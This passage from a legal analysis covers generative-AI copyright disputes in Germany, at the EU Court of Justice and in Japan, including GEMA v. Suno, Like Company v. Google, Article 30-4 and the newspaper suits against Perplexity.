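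On the **effect on the market**, GEMA argued only that people listen to Suno's versions instead of the originals. Because its case did not include lost training fees, the judges avoided the circular argument about such fees that has troubled American courts. They did not need to rely on market dilution either. Suno had the burden of proof and offered no evidence that its outputs were harmless. GEMA pointed to online tutorials on using Suno to make covers of famous songs, and to a post by a Suno investor who said she now did most of her listening on Suno.

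There was little evidence of actual harm. The judges reasoned that with 2.2 million visitors in a month, the effect would be significant even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced a copy. Those rates come from prompts containing the full lyrics of a known song, and the judges gave no figure for how many visitors write such prompts. Their conclusion rests mainly on Suno's failure to prove the opposite. An American judge with sales figures from Suno might have required more evidence from GEMA.

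A larger doubt is whether outputs should be used to judge the training. GEMA offered the outputs as evidence of what the training copies were for, and did not ask the judges to rule on them under American law. An American court could treat outputs and training separately, as the US government has urged in the OpenAI litigation. It could then hold Suno liable for six outputs while excusing a training run that used millions of other recordings. Judge Alsup found training fair even while assuming memorisation, though he had no infringing outputs before him. The Munich judges had to decide only on the six songs, and their order does not forbid Suno to train on anything else.

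Under American law, judges have discretion over whether to grant an injunction, so the panel applied the American test for that too. It prohibited Suno from copying the six songs in the United States to train a music model, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges noted that under international law a state may enforce its judgments on another state's territory only with that state's consent. GEMA would therefore need an American court's help to enforce that part of the order in the United States.

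### Who answers for the outputs, and the appeals

Under German law, the maker of a copy is the person who technically produces it. Suno argued that this was GEMA, whose own people had typed the prompts. It compared itself to an equipment supplier, citing cases on internet radio recorders in which the user counts as the maker. The judges disagreed because Suno had determined the output by choosing the training data and designing and training the model, while the prompts merely started the process. They also denied Suno the protection EU law gives companies that host other people's content, since the songs were Suno's own output.

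This is a clearer answer than American courts have yet given in the similar dispute over Claude's lyrics. However, the judges stressed that GEMA had not steered the model with a series of altered or suggestive prompts, and suggested that a user who did so might be the one responsible.

The Suno judgment does not mention a pastiche defence. The judges cited *Pelham II* only on when a listener can recognise a borrowed work, and their hearing took place five weeks before the Court of Justice decided that case. The defence would have been weak anyway, because the outputs set the original words to nearly the original tunes in the original genre, leaving little noticeable difference and no obvious dialogue with the originals.

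Neither case is over. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the OpenAI case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. After losing, Suno said it would explore all options, including an appeal, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) stressed that the Suno judgment was not yet final. Until it is, GEMA can enforce the prohibitions if it deposits security of €150,000 for each. In both cases, the judges declined to ask the Court of Justice whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, so the appeal judges will have to decide whether to ask.

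## News retrieved by a chatbot: Like Company v. Google

The Munich judges declined to refer their cases to the Court of Justice, but a Hungarian court had already sent the Court four questions about Google's chatbot Gemini. That case, *Like Company v. Google*, is the first about generative AI to reach the Court. It mainly concerns retrieval, which Google calls grounding.

The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thinks developers may generally copy protected works to train a model, but that a chatbot can infringe a news publisher's rights in how it fetches or retells an article. The judges do not have to agree, although they usually follow such opinions, according to Reuters' *Google AI chatbot's use of press items may infringe copyright rules* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reported on November 4 that the judges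 had begun deliberating but had set no date for judgment. The case was still pending in mid-November.

### Dolphins for Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, which are free to read and earn money from advertising. On July 21, 2023, one of them reported that the singer Kozsó hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton and keep them in an aquarium there. He said he had dreamed of it for over two decades. Somebody later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared the dolphins would not adapt. None of this was in the article. (The pool does not add up either, since one of that size and depth would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

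Like Company claims that Google infringed its rights continuously between June 13, 2023 and May 31, 2024. It complained that Gemini's summary was thorough enough to make a visit to its site unnecessary, which reduced its traffic and advertising income, according to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026). According to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, Google argued that the articles were already open to everyone, so Gemini's answers reached no new public. It also argued that any resemblance was incidental or a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, and invoked the EU exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining.

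Like Company bases its claim on the press publishers' right, not on copyright. Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive gives this right to publishers established in the EU, and it lets them control whether online services reproduce their publications or make them available to the public. Like the record producer's right in the Kraftwerk dispute, it protects an investment. It is weaker than copyright in several respects. It does not cover hyperlinks, individual words or very short extracts, and it expires two years after the end of the year of publication. Protection for the dolphin article therefore ended at the end of 2025, although Like Company can still claim for what happened before then.

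The Hungarian court asked the following, in substance:

1. Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public when it displays text partly identical to the publisher's page, and does it matter that the software only predicts the next word?
2. Does training a model on press publications reproduce them?
3. If it does, does the exception for text and data mining permit the copying?
4. Does the chatbot's provider reproduce an article when a user's prompt refers to it and the answer repeats some or all of it?

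### What the text and data mining exception permits

The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, which includes "patterns, trends and correlations". Two of its articles permit copying for this purpose.

Article 3 applies only when research organisations or cultural institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine text and data for scientific research. They need lawful access to the material, for instance through a subscription. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid the mining are unenforceable.

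Anyone may rely on Article 4, including a company that mines for profit. The works must be lawfully accessible, and the exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right to mine them. For material on the open web, the owner should reserve this right in a machine-readable form. The miner may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.

A commercial AI developer normally has to rely on the exception in Article 4, which the EU adopted in 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. Objectors say its drafters had analysis in mind, not software that writes its own articles. Szpunar considered the exception's wording, context and purpose and concluded that it covers training. The wording supports his conclusion, because adjusting a model to predict text extracts patterns from that text, and the definition's list of examples is open. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also supports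 it. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

### A photograph in the LAION dataset

The main national decisions on the exception are the Hamburg courts' rulings in *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled a free dataset of nearly six billion links to online images with text descriptions, which developers have used to train image generators. To check that each description matched its picture, LAION's software downloaded the picture and compared the two. One of the pictures was by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued over that download. The stock agency that displayed the picture online had barred automated programs in its terms of use.

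In September 2024 the regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The judges regarded compiling a dataset as a step towards later research, and LAION had released the dataset for free. They also doubted, without deciding, that LAION could have relied on the general exception in Article 4, because the agency's ban, though written in plain English, might count as machine-readable now that software can interpret such text.

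The appeal court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that both exceptions protected LAION. It judged the ban by the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and found no evidence that a crawler of that time could have understood and obeyed a ban in the terms of use. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed that appeal as pending in February 2026.

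The Hamburg courts disagreed about the ban less than it seems, since one considered today's software and the other the software of 2021. Szpunar's position fits the later ruling. Cornelißen reports that he recognised robots.txt as a standard way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, Google's setting for refusing AI uses. He thought that even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. A company that sells software able to summarise contracts would find it hard to argue that its crawler cannot understand such terms. On Szpunar's view, the same sentence on a website may have been useless in 2021 and effective in 2026.

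### Training and the three-step test

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, and the publishers' right covers only online uses. The questions were therefore hypothetical, and the Court does not answer hypothetical questions. Szpunar discusses them anyway, to assist the judges, but warns that some of his views are provisional. If the judges take his advice, their judgment will not decide whether the exception covers training, and national courts will have only an adviser's reasoning to rely on.

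Szpunar began by accepting that developers reproduce works when they train a model on them, so they need an exception. They can rely on Article 4 if they meet its two conditions. One is lawful access, which rules out circumventing technical protection and using obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Anthropic and Meta both downloaded books from Library Genesis, so Article 4 could not have covered that copying. Chhabria, by contrast, excused Meta's downloads because their purpose was training.

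Owners also need to find out whether a developer has respected their opt-out. Szpunar pointed to the AI Act, under which developers of large models must publish a summary of their training data. A small publisher is unlikely to learn from a summary of billions of pages whether its own are among them.

He then applied the three-step test. It left his interpretation unchanged, because he found that training copies satisfy each of its conditions.

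Article 4 does not look like a special case, because it lets any company copy most of the open web. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the American exemption for bars and shops partly because it covered so many of them. Article 4 can be defended on the ground that it permits copying only for one defined activity, only from lawful sources, and only where the owner has not objected, whereas the American exemption gave composers no way to object.

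**No conflict with normal exploitation.** *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Szpunar acknowledged an existing market for training licences. He also wrote that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. That view is close to Alsup's answer to the authors who sued Anthropic, and it leaves little room for the market dilution theory that Chhabria proposed two days after Alsup's ruling.

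The European exception partly avoids the circular argument about licence fees that troubled American judges. An owner who opts out is outside the exception and can charge for a licence, so a market for licences remains. The exception hurts owners who did not know they had to opt out, or who did so after a developer had already copied their work.

**No unreasonable prejudice.** Szpunar conceded that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but noted that licensing so many works individually would carry considerable transaction costs. He added that a tariff with standard prices may be better than separate deals when such costs are high. The word "unreasonable" leaves room for some loss. But high transaction costs support a tariff at least as much as they support letting developers pay nothing, and Article 4 provides for no payment. This is the weakest part of the case for the exception,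 and a legislature is better placed than a court to fix it.

### When an answer reproduces an article

On the questions about answers, Szpunar began by finding that retrieval is an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right applies. Whether Google infringed it depends on what the software fetched and what it wrote. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the test. An infringing reproduction can arise in either of two ways:

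1. The chatbot gets the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing a paywall or another effective technical measure against access or scraping.
2. The answer reuses the article's form of expression recognisably, and to such an extent that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The right is meant to protect the publisher's investment in the publication. It does not protect the facts that an article reports, and Szpunar did not want it to give anyone a monopoly on news.

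Gemini could have answered the question about the dolphins by stating that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wants to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, and that he says he has dreamed of it for more than 20 years. That answer would not infringe, because it gives the article's facts in ordinary words and takes them from a publicly accessible page. This is true even if the user never opens the article, because an answer that replaces reading infringes only if it also takes the publisher's expression.

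Suppose the site had instead published a long feature that begins with Kozsó alone on a jetty at dawn, goes back to his childhood, compares the lake in winter to an empty theatre, and returns to the jetty at the end. A user asks Gemini about it and receives 700 words with the same scenes in the same order and the same comparison, each sentence slightly reworded. Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, paraphrasing does not by itself exempt an answer from the law. This answer infringes because anyone who knows the feature would recognise it in Gemini's version, which readers could use in place of the original.

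If Google's software had bypassed a paywall to reach the feature, even a two-line answer that reported only facts would not protect Google. The copy the software made when it fetched the page would infringe.

Gemini's actual answer was probably lawful. Szpunar found that it did not appear to meet the test, and Gemini is unlikely to have copied the description of a pool that does not exist.

Szpunar's second criterion is harder for publishers to meet than the tests EU law applies to authors or record producers. Under *Mio* and *konektra*, copying one recognisable creative element is enough to infringe copyright, even if the copy does not replace the original. If the journalist who wrote the feature had kept her copyright, she might therefore win a case over a much shorter retelling than her publisher could. Like Company told the Court that it claimed no copyright in its articles, so his test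 does not settle what authors can claim.

The criterion also gives the least protection to the publishers who may need it most. A magazine that invests in long, distinctive writing can object to a close retelling, but a local news site sells short reports, and two plain sentences can contain everything a reader wants from one. Szpunar would let a chatbot summarize every story the site publishes this way. For a similar reason, Stein treated summaries of news differently from summaries of novels in the OpenAI litigation.

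### Who is responsible, and when an answer reaches the public

Article 15 also gives publishers the right to make their articles available to the public. Szpunar thinks a chatbot generally infringes this right if its answers to questions on an article's subject systematically contain recognisable expression from the article, to the extent just described. He does not think one close retelling would be enough. The Munich judges had a related concern about the same kind of right when they considered Suno's unpredictable outputs.

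Under Szpunar's test, the provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures that counter them credibly and effectively. A working filter therefore improves a company's position, whereas in the American dispute over Claude's lyrics, filters can count against the company that installs them. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures.

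He did not say what measures are enough in general. Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages, and automatically comparing the answer with its source. A comparison of wording would easily catch copied sentences. A filter that recognises the dawn jetty in a reworded version is much harder to build, and no software can reliably determine whether a reader still needs the original.

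### Can a publisher say no?

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this. According to Schrepel, he reasoned that the bots that collect pages for chatbots do not differ fundamentally from those that index pages for search, and that Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher that blocks these bots may therefore drop out of search results, so not blocking them does not show consent.

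Eight points later in the opinion, Szpunar wrote that his interpretation "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel, who writes about competition policy, thinks the two passages conflict, which is the most damaging criticism of the opinion from the publishers' side. A party has a strong bargaining position if it can refuse a deal with little loss and the other side cannot. A publisher that refuses Google risks losing the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can base its answers on another publisher's report of the same event.

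Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, about three months into the period Like Company complains of, so that a site could refuse Gemini and remain in search. But Google did not design that setting to control the AI summaries on its search pages, where many readers now get their news. The shared opt-out signal that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have said they will honour does not help either, because it covers only training, as Cornelißen notes.

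Schrepel also objects to the evidence. Of the opinion's 239 points, 34 contain a claim about the market, and 18 of those have no citation. One of the uncited claims is that chatbot answers may create synergy with the press and not just replace it. The only statistic, on searches that end without a click, comes from a marketing site, and Google disputes it. Five competition authorities have examined how publishers and Google negotiate, but Szpunar cited none of them. He also did not cite the European Commission's investigation into the same conduct, which had begun eleven months earlier.

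Schrepel concedes that an unsourced premise may still be true, and several of these premises are standard. His criticism most weakens Szpunar's balancing of the two sides' interests, where the publishers' supposed bargaining strength makes free use of their facts look fair. It weakens Szpunar's test for infringement less, because the publishers' right would protect expression and leave facts free even if no publisher had any bargaining power. Competition law is better suited to the complaint of a publisher that cannot realistically refuse Google.

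Before Szpunar gave his opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which non-European multinationals would offer AI as a service and creators would have gained neither a say over the use of their work nor a fair share of the revenue. The worry is serious, because large companies can afford licences that a European start-up cannot. But the opinion gives it little support on training, since it leaves developers free to copy works whose owners have not reserved their rights.

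The test for answers may cost developers money. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* described it as a signal that they should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. Andres Guadamuz had a broader concern. After the hearing in March, he criticised Szpunar's questioning in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026), whose title raises the possibility that the Court might stop treating training and answers separately. Google funded *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study of the case that he wrote with other academics. Szpunar ultimately kept training and answers separate, so a developer that trained lawfully on an article could still infringe by retelling it.

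## Japan's Article 30-4: copying without enjoying the work

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone copy works for data analysis, for profit or not. The exception depends on the copier's purpose, and an owner's objection does not by itself take a work out of it. In the European Union, by contrast, a publisher can stop commercial developers from relying on the text and data mining exception by reserving its rights in machine-readable form.

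Japan adopted the world's first copyright exception for data analysis in 2009, according to law professor Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Parliament rewrote it in May 2018, and the new version took effect on January 1, 2019. The government's advisers had considered a general rule like American fair use but recommended several narrower provisions instead. The most flexible of these, including Article 30-4, are reserved for uses that normally do copyright owners no harm.

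### What counts as enjoyment

The government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970), permits a person to exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, or to let somebody else enjoy them. The article gives three examples:

1. tests to develop technology for recording works or exploiting them in similar ways
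2. data analysis, which includes statistical analysis of the language, sounds or images in a large number of works
3. computer processing, or another use, in which nobody perceives what the work expresses

The main guidance on applying Article 30-4 to AI is the Cultural Council's *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* (*AI と著作権に関する考え方について*). An expert subcommittee advising the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published it on March 15, 2024. The subcommittee took enjoyment to mean the intellectual or emotional satisfaction of reading, watching or listening. A paper maker who prints a painting on trial sheets to test the paper isn't enjoying the work in this sense, and neither is an engineer who copies a program to find out how it works. The subcommittee reasoned that copyright owners earn their money from people who want that satisfaction, so copying for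 other purposes does not normally deprive them of income.

Whether the copier makes something new is therefore irrelevant. A developer can rely on Article 30-4 after copying a novel word for word, while even a highly original parodist can't, because she wants her audience to enjoy what she borrowed. Ross Intelligence, which lost in the Third Circuit, would have had a good argument in Japan, since it used Westlaw's headnotes to train software and its customers never saw them. Its plan to replace Westlaw would have mattered only under the article's proviso on harm to copyright owners.

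The words "in any way" extend the exception beyond making copies. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that it can also cover adapting works, for example by annotating them, and supplying them to third parties. A group that compiles a training dataset may therefore be able to share it. The exception applies only "to the extent considered necessary", but the subcommittee thought that copying a large number of works is not excessive in itself, because machine learning needs a lot of data.

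Under Article 49, anyone who uses a copy made under Article 30-4 to enjoy the work, or to let others enjoy it, is treated as having reproduced the work at that point. A company that collects a million novels for training therefore needs some other permission to open the collection to its staff as a reading library.

### When a developer has two purposes

Under the subcommittee's strict reading, Article 30-4 does not apply if any purpose of the copying is enjoyment of the copied works, even if that is a lesser aim alongside analysis. A developer who looks forward to reading the stories their model will write does not lose the exception for that reason, because those stories are different works.

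The clearest example of a mixed purpose is deliberate overfitting, in which a developer trains a model so heavily on certain works that it will reproduce them. Harder cases involve people who further train an existing model on a small set of works, often by one artist, so that its pictures look like that artist's. Copyright doesn't protect style in Japan either, but the subcommittee warned that one artist's works may also share protected expression.

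Suppose an illustrator draws the same fox in forty pictures, always with a torn ear and a red scarf, in pale watercolour. Someone who trains a model on the pictures to get the watercolour look can probably rely on Article 30-4, but someone who does so to reproduce the fox can't. The copying is identical, so a court would have to infer the purpose from the circumstances, including what the person said, how they did the training and what the model produced.

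The Cultural Council's experts thought that some outputs resembling the training works would not ordinarily show that the developer had wanted them. Such outputs would need to be "remarkably" frequent to count, and even then they would be only one factor. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, says its members added "remarkably" after he objected that developers might otherwise feel obliged to prevent frequent copies. Copies that users set out to obtain don't count against the developer. The Munich judges, by contrast, inferred the purpose of Suno's training from outputs that GEMA had produced by entering the full lyrics of six songs. A Japanese judge who followed the guidance would consider how often users got copies they had not sought.

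Some lawyers think it is a mistake to ask whether machine learning involves enjoying a work, because Article 30-4 itself gives data analysis as an example of use without enjoyment. Matsushita (松下, 2025) argues in *機械学習への著作権法 30 条の 4の適用について* ("On the Application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning") that no human perceives a work during training, so nobody can be enjoying it. On this view, copyright owners lose nothing, since they can still sue over an output that copies their work.

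Ueno answers that a separate provision, Article 47-5, covers analysis services that show people parts of the works they analyse. His argument is stronger, because Article 47-5 sets conditions on copying in preparation for such a service, and these would have little effect if Article 30-4 already excused all copying for analysis. Matsushita's point about owners is weaker for a small model trained to draw one artist's character, because the artist would have to pursue every user who drew it, while the person who trained the model would not be liable.

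If training infringes, the copyright owner can seek damages and an order removing the work from datasets that the developer will use again. The subcommittee thought courts would not normally order a developer to destroy a model, since a model is usually not a copy of its training data. It made an exception for a model that is highly likely to produce works similar to its training data, because a court might treat such a model as a copy. The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about the songs in OpenAI's and Suno's models.

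### Unreasonable prejudice

Article 30-4 does not cover copying that would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests, even if the copying is done without any purpose of enjoying the work. Whether copying causes such prejudice depends on the kind of work, its purpose and how the copier uses it. The subcommittee asks whether the use conflicts with the owner's market for the work or obstructs a future one.

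The agency's standard example is a database organised for analysis and sold by its owner. Copying it for analysis without paying takes what the owner sells. The subcommittee extended the example to a publisher that offers articles to readers on its website and also sells a data feed for software. A developer that avoids the fee by scraping the website may lose the exception if it collects enough to reproduce the creative part of the database.

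Opt-outs matter only through this example. The Cultural Council concluded that an owner's statement that it objects to training does not trigger the proviso. A technical block, such as an entry in robots.txt, can help in a roundabout way:

1. The owner of a website blocks AI crawlers.
2. The block, together with the owner's record of creating or licensing datasets, suggests that it plans to sell the site's contents as a database for analysis.
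3. A developer gets round the block and collects a large amount of the material.
4. The developer may then have harmed the future market for that database, and Article 30-4 may not apply.

The same robots.txt entry can be enough to reserve the owner's rights in the EU, but in Japan it is evidence of a plan to sell a dataset, so it does little for an illustrator who has never sold one. Ueno adds that even a successful claim covers only the copyright in the database, which requires creativity in selecting or arranging its contents, so the individual articles remain open to training. He criticises the agency's 2024 checklist for suggesting that owners can prevent training on their works by selling them as part of a dataset, since they would have no claim based on the works themselves.

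Japanese lawyers use the term "override problem" for the dispute over whether a website's terms of use can forbid what Article 30-4 allows, according to Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works*. Unlike the EU's research exception, Article 30-4 has no provision making such terms unenforceable.

### Floods of imitations and pirated sources

The subcommittee also considered the harm that Judge Chhabria calls market dilution. It accepted that large numbers of AI works in a creator's style could reduce demand for her own works, but concluded that this is not unreasonable prejudice if the outputs share none of her protected expression. "A certain number" of members disagreed, and Ueno says theirs is the only dissenting view included in the document's main text.

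He defends the majority on three grounds. First, copyright does not protect style, so losing sales to an imitator of style harms no interest that copyright protects. Second, nobody doubts that Article 30-4 permits an engineer to copy a program to learn its unprotected methods, even though a rival program may result. Third, the minority's reading could discourage developers from making specialised models. The second ground resembles Meta's argument based on the video game cases. Chhabria's reply to Meta, that a language model benefits from protected expression, could also be made in Japan, because the proviso refers to the owner's interests without saying that the harm must come through an infringing output. Still, the majority's reading fits better with Article 30-4, whose drafters expected it to cover uses that seldom harm anyone.

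Article 30-4 does not require lawful access to a work. The Cultural Council's experts thought that a developer often can't tell whether a copy on the internet is lawful, since only the owner may know. But they told developers to strictly avoid collecting data from sites they know to be pirate sites. A developer that ignores this does not automatically lose the exception, but a court becomes more likely to hold it responsible, alongside or instead of the user, if the model later produces an infringing output. Some members would also count knowledge of piracy towards unreasonable prejudice.

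Article 30-4 would have helped Anthropic and Meta. The Japanese position is closest to Judge Chhabria's, because both treat the purpose of the copying as more important than its source. It also leaves an author with little recourse if a company trains on a pirated copy of her book and the model never reproduces any of the text.

### Retrieval and Article 47-5

A chatbot that searches for documents to write an answer does two things that Article 30-4 treats differently from training. It usually copies the documents into a searchable database, often after converting the text into numbers that represent its meaning, and it may then repeat some of their wording to the user. If the operator builds the database so that answers can include the works' creative expression, the operator has a purpose of enjoyment and Article 30-4 does not apply. If the operator wants only the facts, the exception may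 still cover the copying.

Article 47-5 fills part of the gap by permitting a search or data analysis service to show people parts of works along with its results. The work must already be public, and the use must be incidental to the service and "minor" in view of the proportion shown, the amount and how accurately it is displayed. The article does not apply if the service knows that the source infringes copyright, or if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. The article's second paragraph lets the service make the copies it needs to prepare for such uses.

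A plagiarism checker, for example, compares an essay with a large collection of texts, reports how much matches, and displays the matching passages so that a teacher can judge the match. Ueno also mentions a service that recommends a medical treatment and shows short extracts from the research behind it. In both cases, the user wants the result of the analysis, and the quoted text supports it. Google's book search, which shows snippets an eighth of a page long, would also fit this pattern.

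Article 47-5 fits a chatbot's answer less well, because the answer's text is itself the result. If Gemini had retold a long feature about dolphins scene by scene, the borrowed expression would hardly have been minor and would have made up most of the answer. The subcommittee thought that Article 47-5 does not apply where supplying the work's expression is the main purpose. It also thought that when an AI image includes part of an existing one, the borrowed part belongs to the result and so is not incidental to it. An operator can stay within Article 47-5 if its chatbot answers in its own words and quotes a sentence or two with a link. Unlike under Szpunar's test for press publishers, a long borrowing can be a problem under the Japanese rule whether or not the reader still needs the original.

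### The newspapers against Perplexity

Three of Japan's largest newspapers have sued over this kind of service. Perplexity, an American company, runs a chatbot that searches the web and writes answers with links to its sources. The Yomiuri Shimbun sued the company in the Tokyo District Court on August 7, 2025, alleging that it had taken 119,467 of the paper's online articles between February and June of that year and had sent users answers containing copies of them. The paper demanded about ¥2.17 billion, or some ¥18,000 an article, and an order to stop. It also said that it was losing advertising income because people who read the answers no longer visited its site.

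Nikkei, which publishes Japan's main business daily, and the Asahi Shimbun filed a joint suit in the same court on August 26, 2025. They asked for ¥2.2 billion each and the deletion of stored articles. They alleged that Perplexity had copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024, even though the newspapers had used robots.txt to refuse access. They also alleged that Perplexity damaged their reputations by giving wrong information while citing their articles as the source. This last claim rests on unfair competition law and does not depend on any copying.

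Under the 2024 guidance, the copyright claims should depend mostly on what Perplexity's answers contained. If the answers routinely repeated the newspapers' sentences at length, Perplexity would have trouble relying on either statutory exception, because its stored copies would have served to deliver the newspapers' expression and the use would not have been minor. If the answers reported the news in different words, the number of articles copied would matter much less, and Perplexity could argue that it copied them only to extract facts. The figure of 119,467 articles does not show how many answers reproduced the newspapers' text, so the newspapers would do better to show a court the answers beside the articles.

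The robots.txt allegation is weaker under Japanese law than it would be in the EU, unless Nikkei and the Asahi can connect the block to a database that they sell or plan to sell for analysis. Japanese law could still apply to Perplexity, although it is an American company. The subcommittee thought that sending infringing outputs to users in Japan makes Japanese law more likely to apply, wherever the company is based.

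### The case for the rule, and the pressure to change it

Developers value Article 30-4 because they can usually tell before they start training whether it is lawful. They don't need to negotiate with millions of owners, check each website for an opt-out or wait years for a court to weigh the four fair use factors. Ueno has long called Japan a "paradise" for machine learning and thinks it should use this advantage. When the government consulted on the draft guidance, the software industry group BSA objected to judging training by what a model later produces. It pointed out that one company may build a model and another the product, and that users can coax copies out of either. It warned that blurring the line between training and output would make the law less predictable and reduce investment.

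The public consultation drew 24,938 comments, only 73 of them from organisations. Creators told the subcommittee that companies were training on their work without permission, that imitations would cost them jobs and that the training data included pirated copies. According to the lawyer Yabe in *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, Japanese news media also had "severe concerns" about the exception.

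The creators' best objection is that the theory behind the article does not fit generative AI. The drafters assumed that copying without enjoyment does not reduce an owner's income, because the people who enjoy works will still pay for them. That holds for a paper maker's test sheets. A generative model, however, makes things for people to enjoy, and some of them may pay for its pictures instead of an illustrator's. She could lose customers even though nobody enjoyed her drawings during training. The usual answer is that she can sue if an output copies her expression, and that she never had a right to be free of competition. That position is defensible, but it means the article's original justification no longer covers all the uses it permits.

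The government has so far responded with voluntary measures. It adopted a code of practice, but the public was sceptical because the code is not binding, according to Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026). The draft had urged companies to disclose how they collect training data, Japan Today reported in *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. Disclosure would help copyright owners, since an author who can't find out whether a model trained on her work can't argue about the purpose of the training.

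Parliament amended the Copyright Act on June 17, 2026, but the change described in News On Japan's *Japan Expands Copyright to Include Background Music* gives performers and record companies royalties when cafes and other businesses play their recordings. The government also plans to add penalties to its separate AI law, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

Meanwhile, the agency has been encouraging private deals. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* describes a network of 43 organisations, including creators, media companies and AI businesses, that meets privately. One member, the Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance, has begun to sell licences for using works with AI. Such licences could gradually narrow Article 30-4 without new legislation, because the proviso protects a market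 for analysis data where one exists or is clearly on the way. Owners who start selling their works in that form therefore have a better claim against developers who use them without paying.

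## Japan's test for a new work: the Esashi Oiwake and photo-montage cases

Because people are meant to enjoy a published picture or story, Article 30-4 gives little help to someone whose work resembles an earlier one. Such disputes usually depend on whether the later work is an adaptation, which Japanese judges define using a Supreme Court judgment about a television programme on a folk song.

### A herring town on television

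"Esashi Oiwake" is a song from the port of Esashi in Hokkaido. The broadcaster NHK used a non-fiction book about it, *Singing in the Waves of the Northern Sea*, to research a documentary on the song's origins. It showed the programme on October 18, 1990, without mentioning the book.

The book's author objected to a short piece of NHK's narration. One chapter of the book opens by saying that Esashi once grew so rich on herring that "even Edo", the old name for Tokyo, could not compete. It then says that the herring and the wealth have gone, but the town comes back to life each September for its national Esashi Oiwake festival. NHK's narrator made the same points in the same order. The last point was an unusual opinion, because most people in Esashi thought the town was busiest during a summer shrine festival. An appeal court relied partly on that shared opinion in finding that NHK had adapted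 the passage, and it awarded the author ¥600,000 of the ¥2 million claimed.

In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon the case concerning the definition of the adaptation* (2001), delivered on June 28, the justices unanimously dismissed the claim. They defined an adaptation as a new work that meets four conditions:

1. Its maker based it on an existing work.
2. Its maker kept the essential characteristics of that work's expression while altering, adding to or cutting the specific expression.
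3. It expresses thoughts or feelings in a new and creative way.
4. People who read, watch or hear it can directly perceive the essential characteristics of the original's expression.

American defendants offer new expression as a reason to excuse copying, but under Japan's third condition it separates an adaptation from a plain reproduction, and both need permission. Showing creativity is therefore not enough for a Japanese defendant who has drawn on an earlier work. The later work is independent only if its audience can no longer perceive what was essential in the original.

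The justices added that copyright protects creative expression, so two works that share only ideas, facts or commonplace wording do not meet the test. The history of the herring trade was public knowledge, and the narrator had introduced the town in an ordinary way. The opinion about September was the author's own, but anyone may express the same opinion. The justices also found no originality in the order of the facts. They noted that the narration was far shorter than the passage and ran over NHK's own footage, so viewers could not directly perceive the author's expression.

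That last remark was not strictly necessary, because the claim had already failed if everything the two texts shared was unprotected. The remark suggests that a later maker's own material can sometimes obscure the original, which EU courts cannot consider when they apply *Mio*. The more obvious objection to the method is that almost any non-fiction passage can be broken down into facts, opinions and an order, none of them protected alone, although the combination may be creative. The method suits facts about a herring town better than the invented plot of a novel, a difference that Judge Stein also recognised in the OpenAI litigation.

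### Six skiers and a giant tyre

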